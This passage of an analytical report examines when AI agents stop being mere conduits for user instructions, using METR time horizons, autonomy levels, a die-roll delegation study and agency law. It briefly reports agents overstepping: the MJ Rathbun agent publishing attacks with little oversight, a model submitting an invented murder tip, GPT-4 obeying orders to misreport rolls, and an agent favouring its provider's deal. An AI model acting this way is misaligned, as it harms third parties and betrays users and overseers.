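MJ Rathbun ran for days, published on the open web and had an operator who didn't want to be consulted, whereas autocomplete proposes a few words and waits. The two differ in how much work they do on one instruction, what actions they can take, and how far they proceed without a person's approval. A system might stop being a conduit once it has enough of any one of these properties.

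| Case | Task length | Range of actions | Autonomy | Latitude | Value-laden choices found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | From one word to a couple of dozen | Proposing text | The writer accepts or ignores each suggestion | Narrow | Yes: which pronouns to suggest |
| Chat answer, user names the side to argue | One reply | Writing text | The user decides what to do with the reply | Narrow | Almost none |
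| Chat answer, user wants help deciding | One reply | Writing text | The user decides what to do with the reply | Wide | Yes: whether to agree, disagree or abstain |
| Shopping agent | One purchase | Choosing a product and paying | Nobody approves the choice | Wide if the request names no requirements | Yes: price against quality, whose dissatisfaction counts |
| Comet's Assistant | Several pages of a shop | Directing the user's browser | Works from the user's request | Depends on the request | The court did not ask |
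| Coding agent | About ten actions per prompt, occasionally over 100 | Editing files, running commands | From approval of every step to automatic checks | Narrow to wide | Yes: whether to disclose the use of AI |
| Agent that checks in | Any number of actions | Any | Pauses at the open choices it recognises | Shrinks with each answer | Yes: which questions to ask |
| MJ Rathbun | At least 59 hours | Submitting code, publishing posts | The operator seldom stepped in | Very wide | Yes, unless the operator ordered the attack |
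| False murder tip | One form | Browsing, submitting forms | Nobody approved the form | Wide, but did not cover the tip | No: an error |

Researchers and reporters picked most of these cases because they expected to find something, so the last column can't show how common value-laden choices are. But it can help test for a threshold. If systems stopped being conduits above a certain length, range or autonomy, the cases above that line would involve choices the user had not settled, and the cases below it would not. One case that doesn't fit this pattern is enough to rule out a threshold, though that property may still make such choices more common. Autocomplete is a problem for all three candidates because it is at or near the bottom on each, yet Google still had to decide which pronouns it could suggest for investors and nurses.

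### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to do the task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length, *t*.
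2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts success from length, P(success) = σ(*a* − *b* log *t*), where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the formula for reward models, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for that model.
4. The horizon is the length at which this probability is one half, which is where log *t* = *a*/*b*.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeded half the time. That rate is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

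METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest estimate in March was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6.

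The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The earlier set of tasks had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under different ways of handling the uncertainty in human times, while a plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

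METR's time horizons don't measure discretion, because its tasks leave as little room for it as possible. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, so that the comparison is fair to both the model and the human. A longer horizon therefore shows that a model can complete harder tasks when someone else has already decided what counts as completing them. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

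*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR points out that professionals draw on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with a project, none of which appears in a written instruction. Part of the gap may therefore come from what real instructions leave out, although the ratios alone can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

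The November update also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the best recent models came much closer than those of a year ago. These scores measure how good the models' choices were by the staff's standards, not how much discretion the models exercised. A model that designs a useless evaluation has still chosen what to test and how. METR (2026) keeps the two subjects apart in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, saying that the summary does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

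### Long jobs with little latitude, short answers with a lot

Suppose an archive tells an agent to copy 40,000 scanned letters to a new server overnight, name each file after its catalogue number, compare every copy with the original, and list any failures without trying to fix them. The job takes nine hours and well over 100,000 actions. Two competent models would produce the same files with the same names, and their lists of failures would differ only if different copies failed. The agent is very nearly a conduit, even though this is one of the longest jobs in the report by running time and number of actions.

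METR wouldn't count one short task repeated 40,000 times as a long task. It uses the term for a unit of work that nobody can trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault. Even a task that is long in this sense may not involve value-laden choices. For example, a mathematician may need weeks to find a computer-checkable proof of a stated theorem. An agent doing this work chooses the lemmas and the order of the steps, and there may be thousands of acceptable proofs, but as long as the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true, nobody gains or loses by the choice.

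A short task can leave far more to the model than a long one. The models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment chose an investment portfolio in a single token, and the investor had said nothing about risk. A manager who asks a chatbot only for the name of which of two employees to make redundant will get a one-word answer. A minimum length couldn't classify the archive's overnight job as conduit use without classifying the redundancy decision that way too. Length doesn't show how much users leave to the model in coding sessions either, because experts specify more than novices do and still set off longer chains of actions.

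A supporter of the length threshold could reply that the archive is a special case because copying is easy to specify. Few people could write out everything they want from a week of varied work, and those who could would already have done much of it. This is a good reason to expect long tasks to contain more open choices than short ones. But it only makes length a rough guide to latitude, which is unnecessary if the open choices can be counted directly.

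### How open choices add up

Assume that one action in five involves an open choice, and that the agent's choice matches what the user would have wanted 95 per cent of the time. Assume also that the matches are independent, so that getting one choice right makes the next neither more nor less likely to be right. After *n* actions the agent has made *n*/5 open choices, and the probability that all of them match is

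P(all match) = 0.95^(*n*/5).

| Actions | Open choices | Probability that all match | Average number of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.006 | 5 |

An agent that follows its user's wishes in 99 per cent of its actions will probably depart from them at least once in a task of 100 actions. This need not be alarming, because the average number of departures is only one, and it may be trivial.

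The table shows no sudden drop, because every open choice multiplies the probability by 0.95. The first choice lowers it the most, by five percentage points, while the twentieth lowers it by about two. The probability falls below one half at the fourteenth open choice, around the seventieth action, but one half is just a round number. A user who doesn't mind small departures could let the agent run much longer, and one who is arranging a funeral might not want it to get past ten.

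In the formula, task length matters only because it adds open choices. If the user specifies enough that only one action in 50 is open, a task of 100 actions contains two open choices, and both match with probability 0.90, as in the original task of ten actions. If nothing is open, as in the archive, the probability stays at 1 however long the agent runs.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose that all twenty choices in a task of 100 actions depend on one belief, that the user wants everything as cheap as possible, and that this belief is right for 95 per cent of users. The probability that all twenty choices match is then 0.95, and it would be the same for two hundred. With twenty choices, the average is still one mismatch per task, but the mismatches all fall on one user in twenty, whose whole evening, from the restaurant to the taxi home, is arranged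 on the wrong principle. Real tasks lie between full independence and complete dependence on one belief. The agent may also learn about the user as it works, which would raise the 95 per cent, or lose track of an early instruction, which would lower it.

The calculation also depends on the user having a wish that the agent can match. When Tom asks for "somewhere nice" with no place in mind, he has no such wish, so a model could match every wish he does have and still choose much of his evening.

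### When output takes effect without a person

The range of actions is a more promising threshold, because there is a clear change when a system's output takes effect without a person carrying it out. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this directness of impact and describes it as one of four characteristics that tend to make an algorithmic system more agentic.

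Suppose Tom puts the same request to the same model twice, once in a chat window and once through an agent with a payment card, and the model picks the same restaurant both times. In the chat window, Tom has to book the table himself, so he can reject the choice before anything happens. The agent books the table and pays a deposit even if Tom is distracted, and nine colleagues change their plans before he has looked at the booking. He can still cancel, but that now costs money.

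In both versions, the model chose the restaurant. Tom's request didn't determine which one, and another model might have chosen differently. If Tom usually books whatever the chatbot recommends without reading past the name, his only part in the first version is to press a button.

The content of the recommendation didn't come from the user, which weakens the conduit defence whether or not anybody acts on it. Someone might object that only decisions, not recommendations, should count as discretion. This objection relies on Dworkin's second sense of discretion, having the final say, and it is stronger on the question of who must answer for the booking than as support for the conduit defence.

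With a wider range of actions, an instruction can leave more open. If Tom's agent has no email account, "arrange a farewell dinner" can't result in an invitation that leaves out the contractors. If it has one, the same words permit hundreds of different guest lists and wordings. New tools can add to the outcomes that an instruction permits, but they don't settle which of them the user wants. They make no difference when the instruction is already specific. If an agent with a payment card, a browser and access to all of Tom's accounts is told to pay a £212 invoice to a named supplier today, it still has only one thing to do.

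A system can therefore have a wide range of actions and no latitude, or a narrow range and plenty of latitude, as the chat answers showed. Restricting the range is still one of the most useful precautions available. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had only been able to write text, it would have been just as ready to invent the tip, but the tip would have stayed in a log at Anthropic.

### Five roles for the user

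Autonomy is the candidate that most people have in mind when they say that an agent is no longer a tool. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and divide it into five levels according to the role left to the user. Applied to Marta's dinner, the roles would look roughly like this:

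1. *Operator.* Tom plans the evening himself and calls on the agent for particular jobs, such as listing restaurants near the office.
2. *Collaborator.* Tom and the agent draw up the plan together and split the work. Tom can edit anything the agent has done or take over a job at any point.
3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks Tom for his preferences along the way. He can send comments and pause it, but he doesn't take over.
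4. *Approver.* The agent does the work and comes to Tom for approval, for instance before it pays the deposit.
5. *Observer.* Tom watches.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which doesn't rise automatically with its capability. To support this, they describe how an agent could work at different levels with the same model, tools, computer and request. In their example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An agent at the lowest level suggests search terms and summarises reports when the user asks, while one at the third level writes the research plan and consults the user about which literature to explore. Even a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot on a simple task.

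The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but "developers" is too narrow, because operators and users also change how autonomous an agent is. MJ Rathbun's operator raised that agent's autonomy with a few impatient messages, and Claude Code's users let it run with fewer approvals as they gained experience. Capability also limits how low autonomy can be set, because an agent has to notice an open choice before it can ask about it. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent could do so reliably, even at the lowest level of autonomy, where the user is supposed to be in charge at all times.

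Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large numbers of sums that nobody checks. It has high autonomy but no more latitude than a pocket calculator. Conversely, a person who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for fraud is fully an operator, because the chatbot does nothing until the person types and nothing follows unless the person acts. Yet the chatbot has latitude in how it answers, and the question involves a conflict between loyalty and the interests of whoever is losing money.

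This matters for one of their proposals, a certificate in which an independent body would state how autonomously an agent behaves. It would help a customer who wants to know how often the agent will ask questions. But it wouldn't cover how the agent makes decisions without asking, so two agents with the same certificate could book very different dinners.

Chan and colleagues' four characteristics are underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how, comes closest to latitude. They rightly list it separately, since people often assume that it accompanies the other three. But their definition covers only the means to a given goal. The agent that proves a theorem scores highly on it without making any value-laden choices, and the definition doesn't cover the choice a user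 leaves open by asking which of two goals to pursue.

### Ten die rolls, instructed in three ways

To isolate the effect of latitude, a study would keep task length, range of actions and autonomy fixed and vary only the instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, although they were studying whether people cheat more when a machine cheats for them.

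The participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave all ten reports to a machine. Some of those using the machine wrote rules for it, others chose one of three sets of training data, with reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six, and the rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

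| Who reported | What the participant specified | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | 95% | 90 to 98 |
| Machine, with rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% | 67 to 81 |
| Machine, with example data | One of three datasets | About 50% | 43 to 60 |
| Machine, with a goal dial | One of seven settings | About 15% | 8 to 19 |

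In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Every machine had the same ten reports to make, could do nothing except report a number, and worked without anyone approving its reports. Task length, range of actions and autonomy therefore can't explain why honesty fell from 75 per cent with the rules to 15 per cent with the dial. The earlier fall, from 95 to 75 per cent, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, must have another cause, because the rules left the machine no latitude. Handing over the task seems to make some people less honest even when they have to spell out the lie.

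They attribute the rest to vague instructions making it morally easier to cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has explicitly asked for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and need never think of themselves as having asked for one. A dial with seven settings also offers more ways of being slightly dishonest than a choice between three datasets, which could exaggerate the difference. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could.

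These percentages measure what people requested, not the machine's values, and the machines in these two studies needn't have had any. If anything, the result gives the conduit defence some unexpected support. A person who sets the dial to profit, knowing what that is likely to mean, gets what they wanted, and they left the instruction incomplete by choice. But the omission also gives the user an excuse. If the developer says that the machine only carried out the user's wishes, the user can reply that they never told it to cheat.

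People instruct today's chatbots and agents in ordinary language rather than by dial, and the effect was smaller when participants did the same. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a machine and for a human stand-in. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the level with rules and far below the level with the dial. There was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human. Written instructions can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial setting, and most people in this task seem to have been fairly explicit.

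The third study did compare how the stand-ins behaved. When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4 complied in 93 per cent of cases and the humans in 42 per cent, although the humans earned a bonus for complying. GPT-4 is a very old model, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an order to report six every time leaves the stand-in nothing to decide, so the model that obeyed was a much better conduit than the people who reported the true numbers. A line at the end of the user's instruction forbidding misreporting under any circumstances reduced the models' compliance more than any general reminder about fairness and integrity did.

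Latitude thus works better as a threshold than the other three candidates, but partly by definition, since a system has nothing to choose when an instruction permits only one outcome. The amount of latitude is still a poor guide to whether values are involved. Naming a temporary file involves no values, even with billions of possible names, while Gmail's choice between two pronouns did.

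## Gradual growth or a qualitative break

An instruction can leave the system nothing to decide, as in the archive's copying job, or almost everything, as in "somewhere nice", and most fall in between. This suggests that a system stops being a conduit by degrees. Some people hold that no language model was ever a conduit, and others that there is a definite break. A fourth view is that an agent can exercise judgment and still serve only its user, so no longer calling it a conduit weakens the defence very little.

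### Whether there was ever a conduit

The most sceptical view starts from training. Developers filter pretraining text for quality, and *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) points out that defining quality is already a value judgment, one that language models now make. Later stages of training can add a slant and enlarge it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took questions from American opinion surveys that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They varied one group's share of the answers in the training data from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained three small open models on the resulting sets in five different ways.

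On the questions that the training covered, every model exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 per cent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, more than 70 per cent of the model's answers that matched either group were Democratic. The preference carried over, more weakly, to survey questions outside the training set. When the researchers used these models to train smaller ones, the smaller models picked up the preference even from material that contained no explicit opinion questions. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove the preference. The results show how a developer could pass on a slant without noticing it, but they don't show how far any commercial model leans, because the study used multiple-choice surveys and deliberately slanted training sets.

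In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued more generally that even unbiased scientists can't keep values out of their work. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which no amount of evidence can make certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

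A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* and rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*, so accepting is better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If passing a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the threshold is 99 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. We can estimate *p* from the evidence, but someone has to choose the values of *A* and *R*.

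Suppose a user sends a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The reply depends both on how well the model identifies mushrooms and on how confident it must be before it says yes. The user didn't specify this threshold, so it comes from training, whether or not anyone at the developer ever considered mushrooms.

The chatbot could try to avoid the problem by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to the user. Rudner considered the same approach for scientists and rejected it, because anyone who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97 per cent. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. A chatbot is more like an adviser than a laboratory, and a forager deciding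 whether to eat something needs a yes or no answer.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Scientists can also be wrong when they choose a method, decide which data are sound, or interpret the results. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both. Users of the finished study never see most of these choices and so can't correct for them, and users of a language model are in the same position.

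This line of thought can prove too much. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) concludes that no data-based system is neutral or objective. If that is a reason to deny that anything is a conduit, then even a keyboard isn't one, since somebody chose its layout. The term would then no longer distinguish a keyboard from a shopping agent, or help a customer decide which of the two needs watching.

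Part of the answer is in Douglas's own account, which holds that social and ethical values have to enter where a mistake would have consequences beyond science. That leaves plenty of choices where they don't have to. Values can also shape a system without affecting what it does with a given instruction. Whoever arranged the letters on a keyboard had reasons, but anyone who presses T gets a T on any brand with that layout. Similarly, Pradhan and colleagues could detect a model's own side in its activations while the model argued whatever the user had asked it to argue.

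The sceptics are right about where a model's values come from, but that doesn't mean a model never acts as a conduit. Their argument is a stronger objection to the assumption that a model has a neutral default to fall back on when its instructions don't cover a situation.

### The sorites argument

Suppose Tom writes an instruction that specifies the eight guests, the restaurant, the time, the menu, the price limit and the exact wording of the invitation. He then deletes one detail at a time until only "sort something out for Marta" remains. The agent is a conduit at the start and plainly isn't one at the end, but no single deletion seems to cause the change.

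This is a version of the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. In its original form, the argument runs:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. Therefore, after 9,999 removals, the one remaining grain is a heap.

Both premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, but the conclusion is absurd. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know that number. Others think truth comes in degrees, so each application of the second premise is slightly less than true, and the shortfalls add up as small chances of a mismatch do over a long task. Few philosophers conclude that a heap is no different from a grain.

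This reasoning tempts both sides of the conduit debate. A defender can start from Tom's detailed instruction, argue that removing one detail never turns a conduit into a decision-maker, and conclude that the agent is still a conduit when the instruction is vague. A sceptic can run the argument in reverse, adding one detail at a time to the vague instruction, and conclude that the agent is in charge even when the instruction is detailed. Because the reasoning supports both conclusions equally well, it establishes neither. The boundary is blurred, but the cases at either end are clear. Legislators who need a line in such a place draw one anyway, for example by setting adulthood at the eighteenth birthday even though people mature gradually.

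The weakness of the gradual view is that details aren't interchangeable. If Tom deletes the menu, he hands over a question of taste, but if he deletes the guest list, he hands over the decision about whom to leave out. The system's role therefore grows in uneven steps, some much larger than others. A smooth change in one thing can also produce an abrupt change in another, as when water cools gradually and then freezes.

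Supporters of the gradual view can accept that a system's latitude sometimes grows in steps. The largest steps come at different places in different tasks, so they don't add up to a single threshold that every system crosses. That seems right about latitude. But something more important may change all at once while latitude grows by degrees, just as water cools gradually and then freezes.

### Candidates for a break

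Anyone who believes in a qualitative break has to say where it is. None of the four main candidates cleanly separates systems that make value-laden choices from systems that don't, because each misclassifies some of both kinds.

| Proposed break | Sharp or a matter of degree | Crosses the line without a value-laden choice | Makes a value-laden choice without crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human decision comes between output and effect | Sharp on paper, blurred in practice | An agent pays a £212 invoice as instructed | A chatbot names which of two employees to make redundant |
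| The output affects people who gave no instruction | Fairly sharp for whether it does, a matter of degree for how much | A telephone line carries a threat | An agent picks a portfolio for an investor with no dependants |
| The system chooses its own subgoals | A matter of degree | An agent chooses lemmas on the way to a proof | A program suggests "him" for an investor |
| No standard binds the choice, which is Dworkin's strong discretion | Sharp by definition, rare in practice | A program gives a temporary file any name it likes | An agent told to book a "good" restaurant favours cheap ones |

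The most obviously appealing place to draw the line is at whether a person decides on each action. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that the harms of a chatbot are "blunted by the relative passivity of the systems", because a person has to interpret the text and act on it. This line looks exact because somebody either approved a given action or didn't, but it blurs in practice because approval can be a reflex, as it is for a user answering a fortieth approval request.

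Subgoals are a less promising boundary. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes the shift from chatbots to agents as one in which the user delegates the goal and the agent chooses the actions. This describes the software well, but where the boundary falls depends on what one counts as the goal. If Tom's goal is a farewell dinner, the choice of restaurant is a subgoal. If his goal is to make Marta feel appreciated, the dinner is a subgoal too. A user can also hand over any number of subgoals.

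Strong discretion at least has a sharp boundary by definition, since a standard either binds a choice or doesn't. But an instruction that sets no standard at all is hard to find. "Anywhere you like" still rules out a restaurant that has closed down, and probably one that would embarrass Marta. Most of the choices examined so far fell under some standard, such as "good" or "typical", that was too loose to settle them. If value-laden discretion began only where no standard applied, the contractors would still have no invitation, and there would be very little such discretion in general.

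### A break in discretion and a break in its importance

The first two candidates fail as tests of whether a system is a conduit, but they do mark points where the same amount of discretion becomes more serious.

Suppose that one in twenty of a chatbot's restaurant recommendations is bad for somebody in the group, for example because a colleague who uses a wheelchair can't get through the door. Suppose also that a user who reads the recommendations and books the table himself notices four out of five of these problems. One dinner in a hundred then goes wrong. If an agent with the same model books directly, five in a hundred go wrong, even though the model has no more discretion than before.

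The size of the jump depends on how carefully Tom checks the chatbot's suggestions. If he usually books whatever it names and notices only one problem in ten, removing him raises the number of bad dinners from 4.5 in a hundred to 5. Removing a person from the process makes a large difference only if that person was paying attention, so a rule that requires human approval adds safety only to the extent that the approver pays attention.

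Discretion also matters more when an agent's choices affect other people. Tom chose to use the agent, and he can decide that saving an hour is worth the occasional bad booking if only he has to live with the result. The colleague in the wheelchair never agreed to that risk. Riedl and Desai note that computer scientists usually model only the agent and the person it serves, whereas the law of agency has always covered the people on the other side of the transaction as well. This break, too, can occur with no change in the agent's latitude, since it may choose from the same list of restaurants whether it is booking for Tom alone or for Tom and nine colleagues.

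Discretion can also jump without becoming more important, as it does when Tom stops specifying the name of a calendar file.

The gradual view and the belief in a break are compatible because they can be about different things. An AI system's discretion mostly grows by degrees, with some jumps whose size depends on the task. The moral importance of that discretion can change suddenly when an attentive person is no longer involved or when the consequences reach people who never agreed to them. Similarly, in Rudner's comparison of a drug with belt buckles, two inspectors can face equally uncertain evidence and have equal freedom to judge it, but only a mistake about the drug could poison someone.

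### An employee who uses judgment

The fourth view is that AI agents make choices, but that this is not a problem. People hire lawyers, assistants and estate agents because they will use judgment, and still regard them as working for the client.

Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, develops the idea in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could think and learn about anything a person can. Herd expects developers to make AGI safe by training it to follow instructions, rather than by giving it good values and letting it act on them. His slogan for this is "do what I mean and check".

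Herd models his system on a good employee. When first asked to prepare some reports, this employee confirms which reports they will prepare, where the figures will come from and when they will finish. If told to increase sales of one product, they don't do it by taking customers from another. Even if they are certain that the boss deep down wants a holiday, they don't clear the boss's diary without asking. Herd's system learns only what people tend to mean by their words. He doesn't want it to also aim at being helpful, because it would then have to decide what counts as help.

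The law has long treated human agents similarly. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes and explains the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, under which an agent has express authority to do what the principal (the person the agent acts for) directed, and implied authority to do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If a principal sends an agent across the country with a package, the agent may buy fuel at the principal's expense. The agent must interpret the instruction as they know the principal intends it or, if they don't know, as a reasonable person in their position would.

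Implied authority has limits. In one of the casebook's examples, Paul asks Adam to buy first-edition gaming books for him. Adam has implied authority to sign the purchase contract. But the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has slipped in a clause that would send Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to agree to that. In a similar real case, a court held that a tax and estate lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form had no authority to do so.

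Applied to software, the test would let the agent that arranges Marta's dinner pay a normal deposit without asking, and it would rule out the invented murder tip.

The test is less useful for choosing among actions that are all within an agent's authority. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who tells an agent to send a document so that it arrives by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. An agent who has heard about recent problems with the post and pays the $95 has acted within their authority, and so presumably has one who chooses the post to save $20. Similarly, a guest list with the contractors and one without them could each be a reasonable reading of "the team".

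Agency law relies on a duty of loyalty to govern choices within the limits. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, and bars the agent from taking a benefit from a third party for acting on the principal's behalf. This supports Herd's view, because it shows that judgment and service can go together. The law requires loyalty because agents make choices, which a telephone line does not, so the duty also counts against the telephone-line comparison.

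Riedl and Desai note a gap in the analogy. Unlike a human agent, software doesn't agree to the role and can't lose money or go to prison for abusing it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would fill the gap by placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that train and deploy AI agents.

### When the user has no view

*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, argues against Herd's proposal. It says that every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the AI must either use its own judgment or ask, and asking leads to a regress much like the one that check-ins face. It adds that people's wishes conflict with one another. The essay concludes that an AI able to handle these problems would need a nearly full understanding of what its developers value.

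Herd replies that a system can follow someone's intention "only when it exists", at the moment they form a specific one. This limit is sensible and answers the charge that his proposal is incoherent, but it means Herd concedes the point that critics of the conduit defence most want to establish. When the user has no intention on some point, the agent still has to do something, and what it does then comes from training that the developer shaped.

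In the comments on Herd's later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), one reader suggests that an AI which followed instructions perfectly would be no different from one that shared its user's values, since it would need those values to know what the user meant. Another replies that a person's values don't always have a single correct reading. Someone who repeatedly fails to quit smoking may really want to quit but lack the willpower, or may really want to smoke but feel social pressure to quit. An agent shopping for this person has to favour one reading when it decides whether to buy cigarettes. Herd accepts that there is a continuum between following instructions and sharing values, but argues that the instruction-following end is "much more fault-tolerant", because the user can always explain further and the AI can always ask.

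That is a strong argument about safety, because a system that waits for correction will do less damage when it is wrong than one that doesn't. The argument applies less to discretion, because users correct only the mistakes they notice, and a user who had no view beforehand may see nothing to correct.

A better answer to the problem of missing views is for developers to disclose their defaults and let users change them. If Tom's agent showed him the line "Guests: permanent staff only" with a button to change it, and he didn't press the button, the guest list would be his decision in a way it wasn't before. This works well for choices a developer can anticipate, since models like those in Du's study reliably follow a rule once someone states it.

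But disclosure has to meet some demanding conditions. Users usually can't see the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to assess whose values the prompt reflects. It adds that a company can edit the prompt instantly, so even an accurate disclosure could be out of date within hours. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. People who use an agent may also never see the options it passed over.

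Under the Restatement, a human agent with a conflict of interest can go ahead only if the principal consents after learning all the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction. By that standard, a clause in the terms of service letting the assistant use its judgment would count for very little as disclosure.

The hardest condition to meet is that the developer must know the defaults. A developer can easily disclose a preference for permanent staff if someone wrote it into the system. But no one specified Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row of a shop page, and researchers had to run thousands of trials to measure it. Liu and colleagues' smaller models picked up political leanings from material with no explicit political questions in it, so a developer who inspected that material could reasonably have judged it politically neutral.

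Changing a default may not be simple either. When the same researchers tried to remove a political preference from one model, a second round of training on a roughly balanced set of worked examples could remove it. A popular alternative, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left the preference nearly intact unless opposing opinions clearly outnumbered the original ones. Some approaches that used reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture the researchers tried.

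So an agent can serve its user alone on every point where the user has a view, or would form one if asked. On the remaining points it can at best avoid serving anyone else, which is still worth having. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with the seller. A duty of loyalty would forbid that, but it gives no guidance on the contractors, because Tom's interests are the same either way.

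### From a hammer to an AI with its own goals

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a spectrum of possible AI systems. One end is wholly obedient AI, which he compares to a hammer that will drive in a nail or break a skull, as its owner wishes. The other end is an AI that has its own goals and helps people only when it is paid or feels like it. MacAskill thinks the spectrum probably has several dimensions, and that the interesting debate is about systems between the two ends.

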